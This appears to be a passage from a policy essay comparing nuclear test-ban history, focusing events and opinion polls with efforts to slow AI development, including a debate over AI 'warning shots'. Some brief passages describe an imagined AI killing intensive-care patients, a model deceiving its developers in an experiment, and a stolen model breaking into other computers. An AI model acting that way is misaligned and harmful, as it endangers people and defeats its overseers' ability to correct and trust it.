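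Leaving out underground tests also made the treaty easier for the armed forces to accept. Graham (1989), in *The Politics of Failure*, a doctoral thesis on arms control and public opinion, notes that by 1957 the United States had shown that it could test large devices underground. The heads of the American armed forces supported the treaty in return for "safeguards", including a commitment to increase testing. Each side therefore gave up a way of testing that it could largely replace, much as DuPont gave up CFCs when it had alternatives to sell.

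### How Americans answered pollsters

Graham compared 42 national and 18 state polls and concluded that Americans distinguished a unilateral halt from a mutual one. Most opposed stopping American tests alone, but most supported an agreement that would also stop Soviet tests. The table combines some of Graham's figures with others from *American Public Supports Nuclear Weapons Test Ban*, a 1990s campaign document by the Coalition to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, and *Test-Ban Pact Has Cautious Support Of 73% of Americans, Poll Shows*, by the pollster Louis Harris (1963).

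| Date | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| March 1955 | Should the United States stop its hydrogen bomb tests? | 15% yes, 80% no |
| April 1957 | Should it stop if all other nations, including Russia, agree to stop? | 64% yes, 28% no |
| April 1958 | Should it stop? | 28% yes, 60% no |
| July 1963 | Do you favour a test-ban agreement with the Soviet Union? | 73% yes, 17% no |
| August 1963 | Should the Senate approve the partial ban? | 61% yes, 18% no |
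| October 1966 | Was signing it a good idea? | 75% yes, 8% no |

Support for stopping nuclear tests fell in the 1958 poll, probably mostly because the wording changed. The 1957 question specified that every country would stop, and the 1958 question did not. The Coalition to Reduce Nuclear Dangers plots the later figures as a single trend and notes beside the 1958 question that the Soviet Union had just launched Sputnik. In March 1955 the pollsters had asked the same people both kinds of question. Of the 80 percent who wanted American tests to continue, 62 percent also thought a treaty to end everyone's tests was a good idea. Adding the 15 percent who wanted American tests to stop anyway, Graham puts support for a joint ban at 65 percent.

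Public support for restraint disappeared after the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, and 89 percent of people in a Minnesota poll approved of American tests. Graham argues that the moratorium never had firm public support. That is hard to reconcile with Boyer's figure of 77 percent who wanted to continue it in late 1959, unless those people assumed the Soviet Union would keep observing it too.

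Kennedy may have raised support for the treaty somewhat by endorsing it on television on 26 July 1963. Earlier that month, only 47 percent of Americans had backed an agreement without conditions, while another 26 percent wanted safeguards such as inspections. Common Dreams puts support at 80 percent by the time the Senate voted. The polls asked different questions, so the size of the increase is uncertain, but some people who had wanted conditions in July had probably dropped them. The majority had existed for at least eight years, so Kennedy did not create it. According to Graham, he learned of it only after deciding to settle for a partial ban, and several advisers thought he regretted not trying for a complete one.

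### Protest, strategy and fear

Wittner gives much of the credit to protest. He considers public concern a key factor behind the moratorium, and in *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons-Free World* he writes that the disarmament campaign "produced the treaty". His best evidence is the work of Norman Cousins, a magazine editor who helped found SANE, the main American group against testing. Cousins carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev in the winter and spring before the treaty. He also urged Kennedy to give the conciliatory speech at American University in June 1963 that opened the way to the final talks. One of Kennedy's aides said the State Department would never have proposed such a speech.

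But Cousins was useful because both leaders already wanted a deal, so his access to them is weak evidence for the power of mass protest. In most of the polls Graham examined, only about 10 to 20 percent of Americans gave fallout as their reason for opposing tests or supporting a ban. Alexander Akalovsky, an American official at the negotiations, recalls in an oral history interview (ADST, 2016) that the big demonstrations of 1958 were mainly in England. Eisenhower also had his own reasons to change course. Underground tests meant that the United States would give up less under a ban, and the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, who strongly opposed a ban, left in 1958.

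Leaders hoped that a ban would slow the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries, and the missile crisis made them more anxious to reduce tension. The timing supports this explanation better than the one based on fallout, because the treaty came ten months after the crisis, while nine years of alarm about fallout had produced only a moratorium that collapsed.

But fear of war does not explain why the two governments chose to restrict tests, which had played no part in the missile crisis. They had a draft test-ban treaty because people had been demanding one since 1954. Protest seems to be why the leaders negotiated about testing, and the crisis helps explain why they reached an agreement. Neither was enough to secure a complete ban. A private count in May 1963 found that one would fall ten votes short in the Senate, and the National Security Archive (2003) attributes the treaty's limited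 form partly to pressure on both sides for more testing.

### The race after 1963

On the four-level scale, atmospheric testing by the countries that signed reached the fourth level almost at once and has stayed there for 63 years. Radioactivity in the air fell substantially. France and China did not sign, and France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. Testing as a whole did not decline in the same way, as the number of explosions in each five-year period shows.

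| Years | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1954–1958 | 151 | 75 |
| 1959–1963 | 153 | 138 |
| 1964–1968 | 229 | 75 |
| 1969–1973 | 160 | 99 |
| 1974–1978 | 103 | 116 |

Boyer emphasizes that the United States tested more in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before. The comparison is a little unfair, because the earlier period includes the moratorium, but the later American total was also one and a half times the total for 1954 to 1958. The Soviet Union tested less at first and then gradually more. About two-thirds of the two countries' tests came after 1963.

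They also kept building weapons. The world's stockpile of nuclear warheads roughly doubled between 1963 and its peak in 1986, and engineers learned to fit one missile with several warheads that could hit separate targets. Boyer quotes the physicist Bernard Feld, who said in 1975 that the treaty might have been an "ecological blessing" but called it "an arms-control disaster".

Public concern faded quickly. In 1959, 64 percent of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem, but by 1965 only 16 percent did. The Student Peace Union, which had attracted hundreds of delegates to its conventions, drew 25 in the spring of 1964 and disbanded. The antinuclear movement did not recover its strength until the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s.

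Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* attributes the movement's decline to the treaty, exhaustion, and the Vietnam War, which took up activists' attention. Boyer adds that people had some reason to relax, because U.S.-Soviet relations improved after 1963. Wittner counts that improvement among the treaty's achievements. If he is right, the treaty made war less likely even though it did not shrink the arsenals. But once tests stopped putting strontium in children's milk, campaigners could no longer point to the most obvious harm.

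### The complete ban and the 2025 instruction

The Soviet Union last tested a nuclear weapon in 1990 and the United States in 1992. By then the Cold War was ending, so this second and much longer halt is weaker evidence about rivals at the height of a race. In 1996 governments agreed on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear explosions. It cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it. China and the United States have signed but not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Countries have mostly behaved as if the treaty were in force, and since 1998 only North Korea has openly tested a nuclear weapon.

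The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. A year earlier, about eight in ten voters in a six-state poll had wanted it approved, the Arms Control Association reports. A group that favoured the treaty had commissioned the poll, but other polls found similar support. Graham had concluded from earlier cases that public opinion above 80 percent overcomes all political opposition. The 1999 vote suggests that this is wrong, or that it holds only when voters care strongly about the subject.

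In October 2025 President Trump said that the Department of War, as his administration calls the Pentagon, should begin nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, note that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons, and that Trump might have meant missile tests rather than nuclear explosions. Later statements by the vice-president and the defence secretary did not settle the question. Losey (2025), in *Experts: Full nuclear weapons tests would backfire on US*, found specialists agreed that other countries would follow an American test and use the chance to catch up. The United States has an unusual interest in preventing all countries from resuming tests, because it has more past tests to draw on than any other country.

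The instruction does not appear to have led to a nuclear explosion so far. On 30 September 2026 the NNSA (2026), the agency responsible for American warheads, set off an underground blast in Nevada, but it used ordinary chemical explosives to help improve the detection of small nuclear tests. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) connects the blast with allegations that China is testing in secret. A "decoupled" explosion takes place in a large cavity, which muffles the shock that distant instruments pick up. Washington and Beijing are also discussing whether each could visit the other's nuclear sites, according to *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026). The question of inspections, which was avoided in 1963, is still open.

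### Rules that cover only public release

The public release of an AI model is the closest counterpart to an atmospheric test. Most people encounter AI's harms through released products, as they encountered fallout through rain and milk. Training a model and using it inside the company resembles an underground test, because outsiders see little of it. A government that wanted to calm an alarmed public could therefore regulate release and leave internal development alone.

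Some proposals and decisions already follow this pattern. McGuire wants the government to test models before companies release them, and a US government order in June 2026 restricted who could use two of Anthropic's models. Neither would prevent a company from training a stronger model and using it to speed up its own research, which is the most serious route to physical lock-in. Companies might support rules on release in exchange for freedom to work as they choose inside their laboratories, as American commanders accepted the 1963 treaty in exchange for more underground testing. If the most visible harms then declined, voters might conclude that the government had dealt with the problem.

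The comparison is too pessimistic in one respect. Armies earned nothing from open-air tests, whereas AI companies sell access to their models and use the income to train the next ones. A strict rule on release could therefore slow development considerably, unless investors or governments replaced the lost revenue. The comparison is too optimistic in another respect. An underground test seldom harmed anyone outside the test site, but thieves could steal a dangerous model that its developer never released, or the model could break into other computers.

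Campaigners who want to slow the AI race would need limits on training as well as release, and the nuclear record suggests that limits on both would be harder to keep than limits on release alone. The halt to all nuclear testing lasted less than three years, while the ban on tests that rivals could detect, and could replace with permitted ones, has lasted more than sixty.

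## Which alarms change policy and which do not

Governments have ignored many alarms about dangerous technologies, and a few alarms have led them to push a technology harder. Restrictions did follow alarms about tobacco, ozone and nuclear testing, but people who cite these cases as precedents for AI chose them knowing that governments had eventually acted. The cases therefore don't show that a loud enough alarm about AI would lead to restrictions.

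### How famous successes distort the odds

Selective memory can make alarms seem far more effective than they were, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that people raised 200 alarms about various technologies over fifty years, and that governments reversed policy after 20 of them. Suppose also that historians and campaigners remember 80 percent of the alarms that led to a reversal but only 5 percent of the others, because alarms that changed nothing make less interesting stories. They would then remember 25 alarms, 16 of which led to a reversal, so the success rate would appear to be 64 percent when it was actually 10 percent.

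| Invented example | Policy reversed | Policy unchanged | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All alarms | 20 | 180 | 10% |
| Alarms people remember | 16 | 9 | 64% |

Someone who works only from remembered cases will estimate the chance of a reversal at 64 percent, more than six times the true figure, and collecting more remembered cases won't correct the error. They would need to know how much more likely people are to remember a success than a failure, which here is 16 times. Dividing the remembered odds of 16 to 9 by 16 gives odds of 1 to 9, or 10 percent. Even that figure can overstate the effect of alarms. If governments would have reversed 4 percent of these policies without any alarm, the alarms added only six percentage points.

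A real list has the same problem. Heninger, who wrote about the decline of American nuclear power, also compiled *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) for AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. The list has twelve events: the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, the Exxon Valdez oil spill, extreme weather, the ozone hole, mad cow disease, the cloning of Dolly the sheep, the theory that COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory, and three abusive medical studies. Some entries come from AI Impacts' own case studies. Heninger is less sure of the rest because he did not read every source thoroughly or check that it was typical of the research.

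Heninger credits ten of the twelve alarms with at least some change in rules or practice. The exceptions are COVID-19 and extreme weather, whose effect on policy is unclear. If the list were a fair sample, an alarm's chance of changing something would appear to be 83 percent. If alarms that changed something were sixteen times as likely to be listed, as in the invented example, the chance would be about 24 percent, and if they were fifty times as likely, about 9 percent. The real bias is unknown but probably large, because he was looking for events that shaped an industry's rules for decades.

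The count of ten successes is also too high. Two of the medical studies, at Tuskegee and Willowbrook, are credited with the same 1974 American law, and mad cow disease and Dolly the sheep are both credited with Europe's resistance to genetically modified food. AI Impacts also credits the discovery of the ozone hole with the Vienna Convention, which governments had signed before the discovery.

### What an alarm needs before it can change a law

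The political scientist John Kingdon studied why officials take up some problems and neglect others. For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he conducted interviews over four years with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He described three largely independent "streams". In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as something they ought to fix. In the policy stream, specialists draft and revise proposals, often for years before anyone powerful is interested. The politics stream consists of elections, the public mood and the balance of organised interests.

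Major change becomes possible when problems, policy proposals and politics come together, which Kingdon called a policy window. Windows close quickly because officials feel they have done enough, fail and give up, or turn to something else. Specialists therefore rarely have time to invent a remedy after the alarm. They usually attach an existing one to the new problem, so the policy that follows an alarm depends largely on which proposals were already available.

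A disaster acts mainly on the problem stream. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, an encyclopedia article, traces the idea of focusing events to Kingdon and notes that these events work differently at different times and in different fields. Thomas Birkland set out to measure those differences by comparing earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster* (1997), and he developed the argument in a 1998 article. He called disasters "potential" focusing events because many attract little lasting attention.

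Birkland tracked attention through news coverage and the testimony of witnesses at congressional hearings. MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides list the factors in his model: media coverage, deaths and damage, how widely the disaster was felt, how many groups spoke up, and their attitude to existing policy. The model explained attention to earthquakes better than attention to hurricanes. Witnesses who discussed a particular earthquake talked mostly about disaster relief, while those who didn't focused on the federal programme for reducing earthquake damage. Witnesses at hurricane hearings talked mainly about relief, whether or not they discussed a particular hurricane.

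An established community of engineers and seismologists wanted safer buildings, and it got a hearing after each new earthquake. No comparable group existed for hurricanes, so people asked for money to rebuild. Oil spills and nuclear accidents are different because a company is to blame and has critics ready to blame it. Both sides of the nuclear debate could use the same accident. After Three Mile Island, opponents cited the melted fuel, while the industry cited the containment building, which had held.

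Birkland's measure is attention, which is only the first level on the four-level scale. The economist Anthony Downs explained why so much attention goes no further in "Up and Down with Ecology" (1972), reproduced at length in the blog post *Issue-attention cycle* (2018). He divided public interest in a problem into five stages:

1. Before the public notices, the problem exists and worries some experts. Conditions are often at their worst.
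2. A dramatic event alarms people, who are also confident that society can solve the problem quickly.
3. People realise what a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem.
4. Some become discouraged, some avoid the subject and others get bored. A newer problem takes its place.
5. The problem remains in a "twilight realm" of low attention and occasional revivals.

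Downs thought public concern faded about problems that hurt a minority, arose from arrangements that benefited a majority or a powerful minority, and were no longer exciting to watch. Concern about nuclear testing also faded, although fallout had threatened nearly everyone.

Downs observed that programmes and agencies set up at the peak of the cycle usually survive after the public loses interest, and that old problems keep more attention than undiscovered ones. Peters and Hogwood, in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985), tested his account against the record of American government and found that government bodies were busiest at the peak of public concern or just after it. An alarm can therefore have a lasting effect through the programmes and agencies that officials set up in a short period, even if voters soon forget why they wanted them.

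### An oil spill, a shooting, a pandemic and a satellite

On 24 March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef off Alaska and spilled more than 10 million gallons of crude oil. Congress had argued for about fifteen years over who should pay for oil spills, so draft laws already existed. Seventeen months after the spill, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act without a single vote against the final text in either house. The act made shipowners pay more of the cost and gradually required tankers to have double hulls. The spill also stopped a bill that would have opened an Alaskan wildlife refuge to drilling.

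Kingdon's streams fit this case well, but the law only required oil companies to transport oil more safely. They could still sell as much of it as before. Concern about climate change was also growing at the time, but AI Impacts judges that this was mostly unrelated to the spill. A similar law on AI would require companies to handle their models more carefully without slowing the development of new ones.

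In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. About 90 percent of Americans supported background checks on all gun buyers, and two senators, a Democrat and a Republican, proposed extending the checks to sales at gun shows and online. On 17 April 2013, 54 senators voted for the proposal, six fewer than it needed. The Senate's rules let a determined minority block a moderate proposal despite public horror and broad support. Congress passed a narrower gun law in June 2022, a month after a school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, so an alarm that fails to change policy can still help a later one succeed.

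Sandy Hook is famous, so it is almost as unreliable a guide to which alarms change policy as the famous successes are. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (2020), by the economists Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin, avoids this problem by covering 25 years of American mass shootings, whether or not policy changed afterward. In the year after a mass shooting, legislators in that state introduced 15 percent more gun bills. The effect on the laws passed depended on which party controlled the legislature. In states with Republican legislatures, the number of laws that loosened gun restrictions doubled. The researchers found no significant effect in states with Democratic legislatures.

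COVID-19 killed far more people than all the other events on Heninger's list combined. Scientists still disagree about whether the virus came from an animal or a laboratory in Wuhan. Even the possibility of a leak seemed a strong reason to restrict gain-of-function research, which makes viruses deadlier or more contagious to study them. Few scientists do such work, and the United States had already suspended funding for some of it from 2014 to 2017. Yet in December 2023, AI Impacts found no significant change in policy.

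In May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order restricting federal support for dangerous experiments of this kind. In *Caring, the problem within*, written for the campaign group Biosafety Now, the virologist Wain-Hobson says the order came after 13 years of effort and a change of leadership at the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder. He adds that Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia have not followed. COVID-19 therefore had some effect on policy, but its main effect on American rules came only after five years and a change of leadership.

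Sputnik shows how an alarm can speed up a race. The satellite did no harm, but it proved that Soviet rockets could reach other continents, and Americans concluded that they had fallen behind. President Eisenhower tried to calm them and failed. His government founded NASA, paid for science teaching and expanded its missile programmes. NASA's annual budget grew from $89 million in 1958 to almost $6 billion in 1966. Politicians spoke of a "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy used it in his 1960 campaign. By 1961, however, American intelligence had found only a handful of long-range Soviet missiles, far fewer than the United States had.

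The panic over Sputnik did not rule out restraint, since the nuclear testing moratorium began thirteen months after the launch. But the missile programmes predated it and had richer and better-placed supporters than a test ban did.

### The dispute over warning shots

People who work on AI safety use "warning shot" for a harmful but survivable AI incident that might prompt action. Some hope that one will make governments take the larger risk seriously. In *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, the pseudonymous writer lc (2022) predicted that this would happen if the public could blame a disaster on a laboratory. The post responded to people who had concluded from COVID-19 that governments would shrug off an AI catastrophe too.

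lc replies that most people regard pandemics as natural, so nobody has to take the blame, whereas an AI disaster would have a large and already unpopular company behind it. The post's main precedent is Three Mile Island, which killed nobody for certain and, on this account, led to rules so strict that new reactors no longer paid. It expects a clumsy but enormous reaction, like the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, which included new security agencies and a war in the wrong country.

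The distinction between natural and man-made disasters is useful, but Three Mile Island illustrates it poorly because American reactor orders had collapsed years earlier. A country can prevent meltdowns on its own soil without help from others, as a commenter on lc's post notes, but it cannot do the same with the risks from AI.

Elmore, the PauseAI US organiser, thinks hoping for a disaster is callous and naive. In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, she imagines an AI system that controls intensive-care machines and kills several thousand patients to reduce suffering. One hospital blames a power cut and another blames a faulty update. A victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the cause, most people have settled on an explanation or lost interest, and the next incident seems less shocking.

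She argues that an event works as a warning only if people already know that it would confirm the danger, can recognise it quickly, and can see what to do next. She uses herself as an example. She had long thought about what it would mean for a computer to master human language, so when she saw ChatGPT do it, she left her job and soon founded PauseAI US. Hundreds of millions of other people saw the same ability and started using ChatGPT for homework and emails.

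A comment on Elmore's essay quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". If nothing terrible happened, a sceptic can always call the incident a minor bug that engineers have since fixed. The earthquakes Birkland studied support Elmore and Branwen, because they led to talk of prevention where experts had already been arguing for it. Campaigning is Elmore's job, so she has an interest in concluding that it matters most.

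Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs MIRI, go further in *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI able to kill everyone would not make a clumsy attempt first, so any survivable disaster would come from a much weaker system. Companies could then present the disaster as a reason to keep developing AI. If a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, for example, the industry might ask for freedom to build a better AI to defend against pandemics.

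A useful overreaction is still possible. After the September 2001 attacks, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to and now had an excuse. Politicians might use a minor AI accident in the same way to ban superintelligence but, consistent with Kingdon's argument, only if enough of them already wanted a ban.

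Soares proposed a test of government competence in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022). After COVID-19, he had advised people worried about AI to practice by trying to get gain-of-function research banned. Only a few researchers wanted to do such research, and a pandemic had just killed millions. If governments could not stop it, he argued, they would not stop AI, which has vast economic forces behind it and poses a more abstract danger.

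In the comments on Soares's post, Kokotajlo replies that COVID-19 is only one case and that a government can fail at an easy task while managing a harder one. Other commenters mention the slow spread of nuclear weapons, which many states had strong reasons to want. One recalls researcher Anders Sandberg's summary of past bans, that things are easy to ban when nobody really wants them, which is bad news for limits on AI. A British commenter had found it fairly easy to influence policy during the pandemic and wished more people had tried. The 2025 executive order weakens Soares's evidence somewhat, though a restriction in one country five years later would be little use against a fast-moving technology.

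The disagreement is partly about whom a warning shot is meant to influence. Several AI researchers who replied to Soares cared less about governments than about the companies, which might spend more on safety after a fright. Thomas Larsen put the chance of a warning shot below 10 percent, but thought that if one came there was an 80 percent chance of a serious shift towards safety. Lifland estimated each step separately:

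| Step | Lifland's estimate |
|---|---|
| At least one warning shot happens | 75% |
| People worried about AI have a good plan ready | 50% |
| They have enough influence to get it carried out | 35% |
| The plan turns a disastrous outcome into a good one | 5% |

Multiplying these figures gives 0.66 percent. Lifland called them rough guesses, and the total is tiny mostly because of the last step, which depends on how hard it is to make AI safe. On the earlier steps alone, a warning shot would have a 17.5 percent chance of leading to a good plan that somebody carries out. That political estimate is low but far from hopeless, and half of the difficulty comes from having no plan.

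### Comparing the conditions for a response

In 2026, researchers who want an immediate halt to the development of superintelligence listed eight conditions for an effective warning shot. The event must be likely, early enough to matter, visceral, sudden and unexpected. People must attribute it to AI and become hostile to further AI development, and a workable policy must be available. A separate review of Chernobyl, the ozone hole, COVID-19 and other crises lists five conditions for an international agreement: existing institutions, a clear cause, harm across borders, compatible political interests and a ready solution.

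Both lists include a clear cause and a ready response, as does Elmore's in different words. They differ mainly because a national law and a treaty need different things. Chernobyl's fallout crossed Europe in 1986, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which both sides of the Cold War trusted, helped governments agree within five months on two treaties, one on warning neighbours and one on sending help. Neither treaty required reactors to close. The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan received the same severity rating, and the same agency was available, but governments agreed only on a non-binding plan. Germany nevertheless decided to close all its reactors.

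Six cases can serve as a rough test. The column on opponents shows whether anyone could stop the response, at least at first.

| Alarm | Did people agree on the cause? | Was a response ready? | Could opponents block it? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sputnik, 1957 | Yes | Yes, missile and space programmes | No | A faster race |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | Yes, expert drafters | No | Two limited treaties |
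| Exxon Valdez, 1989 | Yes | Yes, stalled bills | No | Safer tankers |
| Mad cow disease, 1990s | Yes, but it was unrelated to modified crops | Yes, campaigns against modified food | No | European bans on modified crops |
| Sandy Hook, 2012 | Disputed | Yes, wider background checks | Yes | Failure in the Senate |
| COVID-19, 2020 | Disputed | Yes, limits on funding | Yes, until 2025 | A late change in one country |

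Mad cow disease suggests that an alarm can change public opinion without pointing clearly to the right danger. The disease spread because farmers fed cattle the remains of other cattle, and genetic modification had nothing to do with it. But it damaged Europeans' trust in the people who regulated their food, and opposition to modified crops rose by more than ten percentage points in many countries between 1996 and 1999. An accident caused by a crude AI system might turn people against advanced AI in the same way, which would make Yudkowsky and Soares's worry about weak systems less serious.

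A response was ready in all six cases in the table, including those where policy did not change. Readiness therefore seems not to be enough, but we cannot tell from these cases whether it is necessary, because none lacked it. The amount of harm does not predict whether policy changes, since Sputnik hurt nobody and COVID-19 killed millions.

The alarms that failed to change policy differ from the rest in that opponents could block the response, but this explanation relies partly on hindsight. With 90 percent support for background checks, many people expected the Senate to pass them, and we know the opposition was strong enough only because of the vote. "Compatible political interests" in the list for treaties has the same flaw, because observers can't predict a result from a condition they can check only afterward. More useful evidence would be how many votes a bill needs, who can veto it,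 and whether the industry's main companies are united against it.

For AI, hostility to further development may be the hardest condition to meet. The 2026 list suggests that an AI-assisted pandemic probably would not qualify, because investigators might never prove that AI had helped and governments would want AI to develop vaccines. A cyberattack on a power grid would create demand for AI defences. If an army won a battle with new AI software, its rivals would want the same software, as Americans wanted missiles after Sputnik. In each case, companies selling AI would have the most readily available remedy.

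*Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that preparation is worth more than most people assume, because work done before an alarm might decide whether the response is good or bad. It recommends making predictions and commitments early, before panic and self-interest distort people's judgment. For instance, campaigners could publish a draft law and name the evidence that should trigger it.

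Elmore's experience suggests that such commitments are hard to keep. She recalls that AI-safety researchers used to agree that a model caught deceiving its developers would be enough reason to stop. When an experiment by Anthropic produced something close to that, the same community argued over whether it counted. A law with a precise trigger would leave less room for argument, but legislators would have to pass it before the alarm, when they have the least reason to.

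## What polls on slowing AI do and do not show

Legislators would have more reason to pass AI rules before a disaster if voters demanded them. Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, and polls since 2023 have found majorities in favour of a slower pace. But few voters choose a candidate because of this issue, and when Americans voted on an AI-related question in November 2026, it was usually whether to allow a data centre nearby.

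### A steady majority

The polling partnership AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. Sixty-four percent thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8 percent too slowly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026), while 27 percent said the pace was about right (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026).

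Other polls from the same year had similar results. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in February 63 percent thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19 percent thought the pace was about right and 2 percent thought it was too slow. Another 16 percent were "not sure", which may be why fewer people called the pace about right. An Economist/YouGov poll in May found that 71 percent thought AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

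CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a September poll in which most Americans wanted to slow AI development but not end it. In March, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 74 percent thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, up from 69 percent a year earlier. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data, a research website, compared five surveys in November and found that more Americans were negative than positive about AI in each.

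This majority has existed for about as long as the public debate. In July 2023 the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, found that 72 percent of voters wanted to slow AI down and 8 percent wanted to speed it up. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023, and was still 50 percent in 2025. However, Gallup (2026) found that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly rose for two years before falling from 31 to 27 percent in 2026, still above its 2023 level.

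Opinion about data centres changed much faster. *Boy, Do Voters Hate Data Centers* (2026), a post on the site Electoral-vote.com, compares two Politico polls that asked about a data centre within three miles of the respondent's home. In January 2026, 37 percent would have supported one and 28 percent would have opposed it. By July, support had fallen to 24 percent and opposition had risen to 41 percent. Answers about the pace of AI hardly moved between 2023 and 2026, even though models improved enormously, so those answers probably express a general unease, whereas the data centre question gave people something definite to have an opinion about.

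### How the choices change the answer

Few people have a settled view on how fast companies should train AI models, so the answer options in a poll affect its results a good deal. In April 2023, just after the open letter that called for a six-month pause, YouGov told people that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed it and asked whether they supported a pause on some kinds of AI development. 69 percent were in favour and 13 percent against. The research group Rethink Priorities asked about a pause soon afterwards and offered a neutral answer. It found 51 percent in favour, 25 percent against and 20 percent neutral.

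A ban can be as popular as a pause if it covers only AI that doesn't exist yet. In a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to digital minds, 63 percent of Americans supported banning AI smarter than humans. The Future of Life Institute (2025), the campaign group behind the open letter, found that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause "until safety is proven". That condition makes the pause hard to oppose, since an opponent seems to be arguing for unsafe AI. Nearly three-quarters in the same survey supported slow, heavily regulated development, so at least a third of the sample must have supported both that and an immediate pause.

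Support for a pause is much lower when people can choose regulation instead. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) reports an October 2026 CNBC poll of MAGA supporters, the president's most committed voters. About 55 percent wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on rules, and 27 percent preferred a pause. This group is less worried than most, so its answers can't show how much of the lower support comes from the wording.

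Voters care less about competition with China than their leaders do. In a Fox News poll, eight in ten voters chose careful AI development to manage risks over rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but slightly under half said the same about competing with China.

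Respondents weren't asked in either question whether they would favor caution if it meant China took the lead, and they weren't told whether China would slow down too. Whether the other country would also stop was decisive for opinion on nuclear testing in the 1950s, when most Americans opposed stopping tests alone but supported a joint halt. Asking only whether AI is moving too fast can't distinguish people who would support slowing down alone from those who would support it only under a treaty.

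### Opinion in other countries

Americans are more anxious about AI than people in most countries surveyed. Pew surveyed 25 countries in 2025 and found that 50 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, while the median across the countries was 34 percent. Ipsos surveyed 32 countries in 2026 and found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. Britain resembles the United States. In January 2025, 60 percent of British adults told YouGov that they would outlaw the development of AI smarter than humans. ControlAI, which campaigns for such a law, commissioned the poll.

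Public opinion in China is close to the other extreme. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 percent of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent of Americans. Ipsos surveys people online, and its Chinese sample is more urban and better educated than the country as a whole. Some respondents may also hesitate to criticise a technology their government promotes, as Kuran described in Eastern Europe. And someone can like AI products and still support an agreement to limit the most dangerous models. The survey suggests only that China's leaders face little visible public pressure to slow down, so if they agreed to a slowdown, they would probably do so for their own reasons.

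### How much AI mattered in November 2026

Democrats won the midterm elections of 3 November 2026 by a wide margin, and people immediately disagreed about whether AI had contributed. Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, collects several voter surveys. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, adds a figure from the head of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, and Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Was this the AI election?*, give poll results from just before the vote. The reported share of voters for whom AI mattered ranges from more than half to almost none.

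| Survey | What it asked about AI or data centres | Share |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll | Was it a crucial or major factor in your vote? | 56% |
| AP Voter Poll | Was it crucial? | About 25% |
| TrueDot | Was it the most important issue in your vote? | 3% |
| Cygnal | Was it what drove your vote? | 1% |
| New York Times/Siena | What is the most important issue? (own words) | Under 0.5% |

Most of the gap comes from whether people rate each issue separately or have to choose one. In the NBC exit poll, 90 percent also called government corruption a crucial or major factor, 89 percent the cost of living, 74 percent the war in Iran and 73 percent immigration enforcement. With the 56 percent for AI and data centres, these shares add up to 382 percent, so the average voter rated nearly four of the five issues as crucial or major. When people can name only one issue, the shares can't add up to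 more than 100 percent, and an issue that many consider fairly important may be the top choice of hardly anyone.

People also tend to say an issue influenced their vote if the question assumes that it did. TrueDot tested this by randomly splitting 1,952 registered voters into two halves. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57 percent answered "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and only 33 percent said yes. OpenAI paid for the survey and had an interest in a low number, but that can't easily explain a 24-point difference between two random halves of one sample.

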